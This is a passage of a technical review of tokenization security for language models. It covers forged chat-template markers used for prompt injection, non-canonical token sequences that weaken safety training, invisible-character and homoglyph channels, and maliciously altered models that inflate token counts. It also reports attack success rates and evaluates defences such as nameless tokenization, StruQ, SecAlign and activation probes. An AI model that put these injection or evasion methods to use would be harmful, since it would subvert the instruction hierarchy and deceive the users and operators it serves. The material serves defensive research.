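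Safety training transfers less well to non-canonical token sequences. Geh and colleagues found that these sequences can lead a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

### Differences between languages

Llama-3.1-8B lost about 12% of its accuracy in the English test and 24% in the multilingual one. The two tests used different benchmarks and sampling methods, so this comparison is rough.

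Ghosh and Jyothi got better evidence from a second experiment, which used only sequences at most 5% longer than the canonical one and the same science questions in 24 languages. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and rose slightly in French (80.9% to 81.3%), but it fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. The mean loss was 2.8 percentage points. Longer input therefore can't fully explain the losses, and a test in English is a poor guide to how a model will perform in Hungarian.

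Ghosh and Jyothi link sensitivity to non-canonical tokenization to the number of tokens a tokenizer normally uses per word. In English, models were more likely to fail on non-canonically tokenized questions when those questions normally had more tokens per word. But when a tokenizer already splits almost every character, few other segmentations are possible. In Bengali, random segmentation lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.7% to 52.6%, while Gemma-3-12B, whose tokenizer allows far more segmentations, fell from 65.6% to 53.8%.

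Fine-tuning a model on varied segmentations may help. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, report that this makes models substantially more robust without adding computation at inference. Ghosh and Jyothi's results are weaker. Their best training scheme raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with random segmentation from 71.8% to 74.8%, but also raised canonical accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8%. The gap grew slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0 points, so the model got better at the task without becoming less sensitive to segmentation.

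### Who can choose the segmentation

A caller who sends only text cannot choose how it is split into tokens, because the server runs the tokenizer. The caller can break up a word with an invisible character, but that changes the text, and canonicalization can remove the character.

The risk lies in software that passes token IDs between components. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system for training AI agents in which one program sends token IDs directly to the model and keeps the IDs of earlier replies. The design is reasonable, but anyone who can alter those IDs can choose how the text is split into tokens. A log or reviewer's screen that displays only the text will not show the change. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a safer design for a similar system, in which agents send ordinary messages and the server controls tokenization, overriding any token IDs that an agent supplies.

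The same text can also produce different token sequences without an attacker. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) decoded and re-encoded 2,048 outputs for each of twelve combinations of model and task. Token sequences changed most often for Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, in 4.1% and 5.2% of outputs. In every other combination, at most 0.39% of outputs changed. The affected outputs differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and no combination had changes in more than 0.08% of its tokens.

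These tests used addition and English mathematics problems. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) found that identical answers with different token counts are more common in other languages. They sent each prompt to a model 100 times. For one OpenAI model, at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili produced such answers. Customers usually pay by the token, so two people can pay different prices for the same text. In German, the prices differed by as much as 15%.

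A dishonest provider could overcharge by reporting a longer token sequence than the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) estimates that this could inflate the token count for Llama-3.2-1B by up to 11.2%, but by only 0.28% under the strictest of three limits on how implausible the reported sequence may be.

The supplier of a model can do more damage. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered four models to use 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as the canonical encoding of their answers, with only a small loss of quality. A company that deploys such a model pays for the extra computation on every request. A check for unusually long answers would miss this, because the visible text is not much longer. The company can detect it by dividing the number of generated tokens by the number in the canonical encoding of the same text. For the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B,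 this ratio was 1.00.

### Decoding and encoding again

Decoding a token sequence to text and encoding it again restores the canonical sequence and erases any message hidden in the choice of tokens. This takes little compute because it requires no call to the model. It works well wherever token IDs arrive from a component that the server doesn't control. To test one of these entry points, the auditor can submit "penguin" to a Llama 3 model as the tokens "peng" and "uin", then check the server's log to see which IDs the model received.

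The program has to treat reserved tokens separately. Otherwise, if a model has spelled out a reserved token in ordinary tokens, re-encoding the text could turn it into the real one. Re-encoding also has to run before GlitchPatch, because running it afterward would undo GlitchPatch's repairs.

Re-encoding a model's own earlier output is harder, because it changes the token sequence that the next reply depends on. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model samples answers and a training program adjusts its weights according to the rewards those answers receive. If the training program receives only text, it may adjust the weights for tokens that the model never chose. For example, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a model that generates "HAVING" as H and AVING, which the tokenizer later splits into HAV and ING.

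Dong and Qin measured how much such a difference can affect training. They split about one token in 25 in a batch of answers and compared the resulting change in weights with the change from the original tokens. The difference between the two changes was 0.56 times the difference between the changes from two separate batches of answers. It is less clear that this harms the finished model. In 18 pairs of training runs, they split a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. The mean advantage was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. The experiments also split at least 3% of tokens, nearly 40 times the highest rate they found in ordinary outputs.

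Training software can avoid the problem by keeping the original IDs. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the IDs of both the prompt and the reply alongside the text. But stored IDs are only correct if the model received them. Suppose an agent sends the conversation back as text, and the server encodes it again before the model writes its next reply. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that using the stored IDs in training then changes the prompt for that reply. The safest record is the exact sequence the model received at each step.

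Software can also prevent non-canonical output. With BPE, every prefix of a canonical sequence is canonical, so the software can check each possible next token and exclude any that would make the sequence non-canonical. Vieira and colleagues prove that restricting a model to canonical sequences, while keeping their relative probabilities, brings it closer to the distribution of correctly tokenized text. The improvement is −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the probability that the unrestricted model produces a canonical sequence. For Z = 0.9, that is about 0.15 bits per text. Calculating this restriction exactly is impractical for long texts, but Chatzi and colleagues developed a step-by-step method that performed about as well as normal generation and took a similar amount of time. This method requires control over token selection, which customers using a provider's API usually lack.

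### Testing only sequences that can occur

Many model safety studies search for harmful prompts by changing token IDs directly. Some of the sequences they find cannot be produced by tokenizing any text, so a caller who sends only text cannot use them. Research tools try to remove these sequences, but *AdversariaLLM* (2025) shows that common filters miss some because they check only the part of the prompt that the search changed.

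Tokens that pass a filter individually can still merge where two pieces of a prompt meet, as "t" and "he" do in GPT-2's tokenizer. The filter in *AdversariaLLM* therefore encodes the whole conversation at once, including the markers between turns. It rejected 56.4% of 750,000 candidate prompts, compared with 54.7% for an existing tool. The difference was small on average, but it affected 94% of the searches, and in some, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filters were unreachable.

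Counting unreachable sequences as successful attacks overstates the risk from text, while other tokenization errors can understate it. After *AdversariaLLM* also corrected faults in spacing and end-of-turn tokens, the measured success rate of attacks rose by up to 28% on some models. An auditor should therefore build test prompts with the same software that the product uses. If the product accepts token IDs from outside, the tests should also include non-canonical sequences, because an attacker can then send them.

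## Stopping ordinary text from producing reserved tokens

A caller who sends only text can't choose how the server splits it into tokens, but with many open-weight models the caller can still produce reserved tokens, which mark where each message in a conversation begins and ends. The spellings of these tokens are public, and tokenizers usually convert such a spelling into the reserved ID wherever it occurs, even in a web page that the model reads.

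### How a document imitates a turn boundary

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of token IDs. A chat template, which ships with the model, arranges the messages and puts reserved tokens between them. In a simplified template, each message might begin with the token START and the sender's role (system, user, assistant or tool) and end with the token END. Developers train models to follow system and user messages, giving priority to the system message, and to treat tool results, such as web pages and emails, as information.

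Suppose a web page contains END, then START, then "user", then a request. If the tokenizer converts END and START into reserved IDs, the model receives the same IDs as if the user had typed the request, so it cannot distinguish the forged boundary from a real one.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared letting ordinary text produce reserved tokens to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form. In Willison's example, the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini turns the published spelling of the assistant-turn marker into the single ID 32001. With a different setting, it turns the same characters into six ordinary IDs that decode to the same text.

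Ordinary text can produce reserved tokens when software writes the whole conversation as one string and then tokenizes it, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does. Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes a safer method, in which the software encodes each message separately and then adds the IDs of markers that have no text form. Mistral's own library has worked this way since the second version of its tokenizer. But developers can also run Mistral's models with other software, so this design doesn't protect every deployment.

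Forged boundaries make prompt injection more effective. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2026) on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter planted instructions while carrying out tasks. Wrapping the instructions in the model's own chat template raised their success rate from 5.18% to 32.05%.

### How many tokenizers allow it

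In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the 256 models with a usable chat template among the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They rendered sample conversations to find the reserved tokens each template uses, then put the spellings of these tokens into a user message, both alone and inside other text.

All 256 tokenizers produced a reserved ID from the message, and 99.6% of them also did so when the message went through the function that applies the chat template. Willison had suggested this function as the better option but had asked for confirmation that it handled the problem.

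The usual remedy is Hugging Face's split_special_tokens option, which encodes the spellings of special tokens as ordinary text. With the option on, ordinary text could still produce reserved tokens in 145 of the 256 tokenizers (56.6%).

| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
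| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The option covers only tokens that the developer registered as "special", and many developers register some markers as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. It most often misses the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Developers probably register these as ordinary tokens because decoding functions often drop special tokens, and the serving software needs the markers to find tool calls in the model's output. The option therefore fails where agents need it most, since they receive text from strangers through tool results.

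Zhan and colleagues grouped 400 chat models into 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, because many models on the hub are copies of a few originals and a count of models would partly reflect Qwen's popularity. The option missed tool or reasoning markers in 33 of these configurations, which covered 255 of the models, so the fault is common even among unrelated designs.

Both audits cover only open-weight models. Some hosted APIs reject messages that contain the spelling of a reserved token.

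### A tokenizer with no names for its reserved tokens

Tokenizers usually keep added tokens in a separate table and search the text for them before dividing the rest into ordinary tokens. Yang and colleagues make a copy of the tokenizer with this table emptied, and remove the step that adds markers at the start or end of a text. The copy keeps its vocabulary and merges, but it cannot turn any string into a reserved ID. They call the method nameless tokenization because the reserved tokens keep their IDs and vectors but lose their names.

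The software then builds the prompt in four steps:

1. Fill in the chat template with placeholders instead of messages.
2. Cut the result at each reserved token that the template wrote, and insert the ID of that token directly.
3. Replace the placeholders with the messages.
4. Encode each stretch of text between two reserved tokens with the copy.

A stretch can contain both template text and message text. Encoding them together lets characters merge across the boundary, as they would in the standard tokenizer, so the model receives the same IDs as before if the messages contain no reserved spellings.

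To state the guarantee formally, let C be the set of reserved IDs that the template uses, and E(t) the IDs that an encoder E produces for a text t. An attacker who controls only text cannot forge a reserved token if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

The standard tokenizer violates this condition when t is the spelling of a reserved token. The copy satisfies it because it can output only ordinary vocabulary entries, which exclude the reserved IDs, so the developer doesn't have to foresee any particular attack. Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered spellings, with changes such as different capitalization or inserted invisible characters. By default, 27.3% of them produced a reserved ID, compared with 5.1% with the split_special_tokens option on and none with nameless tokenization.

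The proof holds only if the reserved IDs are outside the ordinary vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that five tool markers of the model Kimi-K2 are in the ordinary vocabulary, so emptying the table does not remove them. For such tokenizers, their encoder rules out any segmentation that uses a reserved entry and chooses the shortest one left. At least one always remains because the vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes.

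They also warn of a shortcut that fails without raising an error. A developer might call the tokenizer's segmentation code directly to avoid the table, but this also skips normalization and pre-tokenization. The output loses leading spaces and some accents, and an emoji produces no tokens. The shortcut handles plain English markers correctly, so a test that uses only those will miss these failures.

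An auditor can check a product by using its own software to render two versions of a conversation. The first contains a harmless message, and the second adds the spelling of every reserved token to that message, including the tool and reasoning markers. Each reserved ID should occur equally often in both versions. The auditor should repeat the test with the spellings in a tool result, and include some emoji and accented letters to check that they are preserved.

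### The cost of deleting or rewriting markers

A developer can also leave the tokenizer unchanged and filter the spellings of reserved tokens out of the text. Yang and colleagues compared nameless tokenization with three such filters. Stripping deletes each spelling, masking replaces it with a placeholder, and escaping replaces its characters with full-width Unicode look-alikes. Escaping works only if no later step applies NFKC normalization, which would turn the look-alikes back into the original characters.

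They tested five models on 296 ordinary tasks, which were judging sentiment, comparing sentences and answering questions about a passage. They also wrote 200 tasks in which the model was given a log containing its own markers and had to copy the log, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with "REDACTED". The table shows mean accuracy over the five models.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks | Copy | Name first | Count | Redact | All four marker tasks |
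|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 89.1% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 89.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 88.6% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 88.9% | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

None of the defences noticeably affects ordinary tasks. The prompts for these tasks produced identical IDs with and without nameless tokenization, so the difference between 89.1% and 88.9% is noise from GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers vary slightly between runs.

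Without a defence, the models fail nearly all the marker tasks. To copy a marker, a model has to output the reserved token, which can end its answer early. Stripping makes the tasks impossible because it deletes the information needed to do them. With masking or escaping, a model can still count or redact the markers, and it does slightly better at redaction than with nameless tokenization. But neither method preserves the markers' spelling, so the model can't copy the text.

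The log is artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often real users need such text. The loss matters most to people who use a model to work on AI software, since their documentation, logs and source code may quote chat templates. For most other products, stripping would rarely change anything.

Zhan and colleagues ran their encoder on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo, and it changed no tokens. On 57 tasks without an attack, the agent succeeded 69.0% of the time with the encoder and 64.9% without it. This difference is within the noise, and the test was too small to detect a loss of less than about 14 percentage points.

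### How many attacks still succeed

Yang and colleagues then planted an instruction in the user's data, telling the model to ignore its task and reply with a certain code. They varied only the markers around the instruction. In the "forged user turn", for example, the planted text closed the user's message, added a short fake reply and opened a new user message with the instruction. The system message stated the task and gave no warning about instructions in the data.

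| What surrounds the instruction | No defence | Stripping | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

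The forged user turn still succeeds 92.8% of the time when its markers reach the model as ordinary text. The instruction alone succeeds 62.4% of the time, so text that looks like a turn boundary adds 30.4 percentage points, and the reserved IDs add only 7.1 more. Misspelled markers, which never produce a reserved ID, work just as well as correctly spelled ones. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) likewise found that models identify the speaker more by style than by role markers.

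However, the 7.1-point difference is a poor measure of how much the reserved IDs matter. Almost all of it comes from Ministral-3-8B, where success fell from 100% to 67.2% without them. The other four models followed at least 98% of the forged turns without reserved IDs, so adding the IDs could raise their rates by at most two points. With a second instruction, worded as a security check, forged turns succeeded slightly more often without reserved IDs (92.0%) than with them (90.8%).

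Stripping and masking seem to work better against the forged user turn because they also remove the text that looks like a boundary. But they remove only exact spellings, so an attacker who misspells the markers still succeeds 93.0% of the time. Against an attacker who can choose among these five attacks, stripping and masking are no better than nameless tokenization, and they also damage the text.

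Forged system turns succeeded more often without reserved IDs, rising from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the instruction became part of the user's own message. With reserved IDs, it sat in a separate system message late in the conversation, where three of the five models usually ignored it. On Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Every other defence also raised the average, and the 68.0% rate is close to the 62.4% for an instruction with no markers. The rise gives an attacker little, since a forged user turn already worked at least as well on all these models.

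Results also vary widely between models. On Qwen3.8-27B, nameless tokenization lowered the success of forged system turns from 100% to 71.3%. In a separate test on the same model, with forged system turns in 24 retrieved documents, success fell from 100% to 4.2%.

The drop in success for forged tool results is large but comes from a single model. Only two of the five chat templates have a tool role. Success fell from 66.2% to 14.5% on Qwen3.8-27B, but Ministral-3-8B hardly ever followed a forged tool result in either condition. Zhan and colleagues also found a drop on four other models. When they forged only tool markers, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered success by 9 to 20 points.

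### When the reserved ID matters more

Yang and colleagues repeated the attacks after adding one sentence to the system message instructing the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | Instruction alone | Forged user turn, no defence | Forged user turn, nameless | Misspelled markers, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
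| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% | 54.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stops nearly all plain instructions, but a forged turn with reserved IDs gets past it almost every time. Nameless tokenization cuts the forged turn's success rate to 50.0% on Llama and 23.3% on Ministral, about the same as for misspelled markers. On GPT-OSS-20B, neither the warning nor nameless tokenization makes a difference. Yang and colleagues give no results for forged system turns when the warning is present, so it is unclear whether the earlier rise would remain.

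Zhan and colleagues used the InjecAgent benchmark to test whether an AI agent would call a tool named in a planted tool result. They encoded the markers in each forged text either as reserved IDs or as ordinary tokens. Writing the markers as ordinary tokens makes the prompt longer, so the researchers split some ordinary words in the reserved-ID version into more tokens to match the lengths.

| Model | Harmful actions, reserved → ordinary | Data theft, reserved → ordinary |
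|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% → 75.3% | 90.0% → 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% → 39.7% | 99.2% → 49.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% → 11.1% | 92.7% → 27.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% → 26.2% | 78.6% → 39.3% |

On three of the four models, the reserved IDs account for 39 to 66 percentage points of the success rate. Yang and colleagues found 7.1 points, and the difference lies mainly in the tests. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B, on which the IDs added 0.3 points when the model followed almost any text that looked like a new turn, 48 points once the system message contained a warning, and 58 points in the agent tasks. An ID can raise the success rate only if the text alone sometimes fails. Zhan and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier null result by Deng and colleagues (2026).

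Training explains why the IDs have such a strong effect. During instruction tuning, reserved tokens appear only at real boundaries, so the model can learn to treat their vectors as proof that a new message has begun. Zhan and colleagues found in three pairs of models that the tuned version favoured reserved markers over the same text in ordinary tokens, while the base version did not. Qwen3-8B relies less on reserved markers because it can infer the boundary from the text while reasoning. When the researchers switched off its reasoning, the gap for harmful actions grew from 8 to 50 points.

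The gaps were smaller in the longer tasks of AgentDojo, where encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who adapts to the defence can recover most of this loss with text that produces no reserved IDs.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

Text that merely looks like a boundary can be enough to mislead a model, so several groups have trained models to ignore instructions that appear in the data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines this training with a filter. The software puts reserved tokens between the instruction and the data, and deletes any text in the data that spells out these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the pieces of another. The researchers then fine-tune the model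 on examples, half with clean data and half with extra instructions in the data, some of which use fake markers. The correct answer always ignores the extra instructions.

On Llama-7B, the defence cut the success rate of attacks that imitated the real markers from 96% to 0%, and of attacks that used slightly altered markers from 96% to 1%. Attacks that a program optimized for each input were harder to stop, and the strongest still succeeded 58% of the time. The general helpfulness score hardly changed on Llama (67.2% to 67.6%) and fell slightly on Mistral-7B (80.0% to 78.7%). But the filter also deletes every "##", because attackers could use it as a substitute marker. This removes heading marks from ordinary Markdown documents, and a general score may not reflect this loss.

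*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the planted instruction. StruQ only raises the probability of the correct answer, while SecAlign also lowers the probability of the wrong one. On two instruction-tuned models, the strongest optimized attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time against SecAlign, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ, and simpler attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. SecAlign did not reduce helpfulness on either model, while StruQ lowered one model's helpfulness score by about 4.5 points.

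Yang and colleagues compared nameless tokenization with two methods that change the token vectors, but did not test StruQ or SecAlign. Instructional segment embedding (ISE), by Tong Wu and colleagues (2025), adds a vector to each token to show which part of the prompt it belongs to. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different vector in an instruction than in a document. The three models in the comparison have the same base model and instruction tuning. Each cell shows the result with the standard tokenizer, then with nameless tokenization.

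| Measure | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% → 86.1% | 85.1% → 85.5% | 74.7% → 74.7% |
| Attack: instruction alone | 7.4% → 7.4% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Attack: misspelled markers | 74.0% → 74.0% | 5.4% → 5.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Attack: forged user turn | 61.1% → 60.8% | 26.0% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Attack: forged system turn | 98.0% → 66.6% | 20.6% → 63.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

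ASIDE already stops practically every attack, so nameless tokenization adds nothing to it, but the model with ASIDE scores 11.4 points lower in accuracy than the model without separation. The ASIDE paper reports no such loss on its own benchmarks. It also tests only single exchanges, while agents work through long conversations with many tool results.

With ISE, nameless tokenization nearly eliminates successful forged user turns but triples the success rate of forged system turns. A developer who adds it to a specially trained model therefore has to repeat the security tests, even though ordinary text still can't produce reserved token IDs.

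### What a guarantee about IDs buys

If ordinary text cannot produce reserved tokens, the token IDs correctly record who sent each message. Otherwise, a forged message can have the same IDs as a real one, and the model has no structural evidence to tell them apart. The model may not use this record even when it is correct.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) show how often current models mistake fake user messages for real ones. They put the fake messages into tool results, with imitation markers that the tokenizer treats as plain text. Because a model might refuse a request no matter who sends it, they also measured how often each model carried out the same request from the real user.

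| Model | Request from the user | Same request forged in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models treated the forgery almost exactly like a real request. The test allowed attackers to insert any text into a tool result, so products that filter this text may do better.

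Training against one kind of forgery also gives little protection against another. Edelman and colleagues successfully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to recognize the true sender of text that merely sounds like a user, but the model remained vulnerable to fake markers, including imitations of Qwen's own. Training on fake markers did not help with text that had none.

The server always knows which text came from a tool, so a detector can compare this record with the model's internal state. Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from the model's activations whether the model treats each token as tool output. If the model appears to treat part of a tool result as a user's message, the detector raises an alarm. The probe separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly, even though its training data was random tokens with no attacks. Asking the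 model who had written the text was less reliable, because the planted text could contain instructions on how to answer.

The probe needs access to the model's activations, which API customers don't have. Neither the probe nor nameless tokenization addresses planted instructions that don't imitate another sender. For example, an email that asks the assistant to forward a file contains no forged boundary, so defending against it depends on the model's training and the permissions the product gives the model.

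## Canonicalizing text before the model reads it

Safe encoding of reserved tokens protects the record of who sent each message, but it leaves the message's characters unchanged. The message can still contain tag characters from a web page or a blocked word spelled with a Cyrillic letter. Canonicalization rewrites such text into one agreed form before the tokenizer runs. Developers can choose from five steps, but each misses some characters and can damage legitimate text.

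| Step | Changes | Leaves in place | Can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Equivalent spellings, such as the two forms of é | Invisible characters, styled letters, look-alikes | Very little |
| NFKC | The same, plus styled and full-width letters, ligatures and superscripts | Zero-width spaces, tags, variation selectors, Cyrillic look-alikes | Exponents, fractions, mathematical letters |
| Removing format characters (Unicode category Cf) | Zero-width spaces, joiners, direction controls, tags | Variation selectors, Hangul fillers | Persian, Indic scripts, compound emoji, three flags |
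| Removing variation selectors | All 256 selectors | All other invisible characters | Emoji style, some Japanese names |
| Mapping homoglyphs with Unicode's confusables table | Cyrillic, Greek and other letters that resemble Latin ones | Look-alikes missing from the table, misspellings | Digits, mathematics, text in those scripts |

### What normalization changes

NFC is the least disruptive step. According to the Unicode Consortium, it leaves text unchanged if it contains only Latin-1 characters, which cover most Western European languages. In other text, it converts different encodings of the same character to a single form and replaces a few duplicate characters, such as the ohm sign, which becomes the Greek letter omega.

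NFKC loses more information. It turns 2⁵ into 25, so a model asked for the value answers 25 instead of 32. It turns 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe into 11⁄4 cups, which reads as eleven quarters, more than twice the original amount. It also removes the style of mathematical letters, so a bold 𝐯, which may stand for a vector, becomes identical to a plain v, which may stand for the vector's length.

In return, NFKC exposes blocked words written in full-width or mathematical letters. The Consortium compares the K forms to lowercasing, which helps identify a text's core meaning but isn't always an acceptable change to make. It considers them safer in fields that allow only a limited set of characters. These include usernames and order numbers, but not the text of a customer's email.

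NFKC also turns full-width angle brackets into ordinary ones, so a reserved token's spelling may appear in a text only after normalization. Filters for such spellings have to run after this step.

### Removing invisible characters

A program that deletes every character in Unicode category Cf misses variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks, and Hangul fillers, which it classes as letters. It also deletes a few visible characters, such as the Arabic sign that encloses verse numbers in the Quran. Using the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point list from the tokenizer audit avoids both problems.

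Deleting everything on that list does little harm to English text without emoji, but it can change words in other languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner after the fourth and "names of" without it. The correct spelling of the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also contains a non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka contains a joiner, and deleting it gives the first syllable a form that the Consortium calls unacceptable.

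The same document sets out rules for keeping joiners only where they matter. The Consortium wrote them for identifiers, such as usernames, but a developer can apply them to running text:

- Keep a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian.
- Keep a non-joiner between two letters if a virama, the sign that suppresses a vowel in Indic scripts, comes before it.
- Keep a joiner after a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign follows.

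English letters meet none of these conditions, so the rules remove every joiner between them. The rules also leave at most one joiner from any run, so a message in zero-width binary, which uses eight characters per letter, would not survive. This shrinks the channel but doesn't close it, because an attacker could still store one bit at each place where the rules allow a joiner. In Tamil, most of the allowed sequences look the same with and without the joiner.

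Emoji need their own exceptions. In the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026), the family of two adults and a child consists of three emoji with joiners between them. Without the joiners, it appears as three separate people. The Consortium publishes a list of the joined sequences it recommends for general use, and a program can keep joiners in those sequences and delete them elsewhere.

The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag, five tag letters and a closing tag. If a user asks whether England or Scotland won, using flags instead of names, and a program deletes the tags, the model receives two identical black flags. Other national flags are unaffected because they use visible characters for the country code.

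A developer should keep only these three tag sequences. The emoji standard's syntax lets almost any emoji carry a string of tag characters, even though nearly all such strings are invalid, so a program that checks only the syntax would preserve hidden text. The standard also treats codes for other regions, such as California, as valid, but does not recommend them for general use.

Variation selectors usually matter less to meaning. The selector U+FE0F turns a plain pencil symbol into a colour emoji, and a model loses little without it. In Japanese names, though, a selector can record which variant of a character a family uses. NFC replaces some older variants with the standard character, and Unicode provides selectors to preserve the difference. A chatbot can usually do without that information, but software that fills in official forms may print the wrong name if it is missing. Such software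 can keep the selectors that appear in Unicode's lists of valid sequences and delete the others.

Direction controls are easier to give up. They change the order in which text appears on screen but not the order in which it is stored, so a model that reads the stored order gains little from them.

### Mapping look-alike letters

Unicode's confusables table lists characters and a prototype for each, such as Latin "c" for Cyrillic "с". The Consortium uses it to calculate a "skeleton", which is the same for any two strings that look alike. For text that runs only from left to right, the calculation has four steps:

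1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete the default ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

The Unicode Consortium intends skeletons for comparison and warns against displaying them. In its example, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case l. If a model received skeletons, an order for 11 chairs would become an order for "ll" chairs, and the Russian word "сор" (litter) would become the English word "cop".

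A filter can use skeletons safely because it only compares them. It calculates the skeleton of every word on its blocklist in advance, then checks them against the skeletons of incoming words. The table may change between Unicode versions, so the developer has to recalculate stored skeletons after each update.

Rewriting the text itself requires a narrower rule. The Consortium assigns each character c a set S(c) of the scripts that use it, and defines the script set of a word w as

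R(w) = ⋂ S(c), taken over all characters c in w

Digits and punctuation belong to every script, and the definition allows for languages such as Japanese that normally combine scripts. If R(w) is empty, the word mixes scripts. Mapping the letters of such a word to Latin does no harm to "Paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", but the rule would also turn "αx", a product of two variables, into "ax".

The narrower rule misses words written entirely in look-alikes, such as "ѕсоре", which is Cyrillic but looks like "scope". The Consortium cautions that a search for such words flags many legitimate strings, because Latin and Cyrillic share so many shapes. The surrounding text helps distinguish disguised words from legitimate ones, so a check should warn about a single Cyrillic look-alike in an English paragraph but not in a Russian one.

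Developers also have to decide whether to apply NFKC before or after the mapping. paultendo compared the table's roughly 6,565 entries with NFKC and found 31 conflicts (*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*). For example, the old long s (ſ) becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the table (paultendo, *confusable detection without nfkc*). A program that maps first would turn "ſin" into "fin". The official calculation uses NFD, which avoids a conflict between two mappings, but it still turns the long s into "f".

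### The order of the steps

Removal should come before normalization. Suppose a text contains an e, a zero-width space and a combining accent. NFC can't join the e and the accent because the space separates them. If a program deletes the space afterwards, the text contains the decomposed spelling of é, which a blocklist in NFC misses. A workable order is:

1. Save the original text.
2. Decode it, including characters that a web page contains as written-out codes.
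3. Delete invisible characters outside the permitted sequences.
4. Apply NFC, or NFKC where the use allows it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the text stops changing.
6. Look for mixed scripts and calculate skeletons for the filter.
7. Run the filters, then the tokenizer.

Decoding has to come early because a later program might otherwise turn a harmless-looking code into the invisible character it stands for.

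### Faults in published filters

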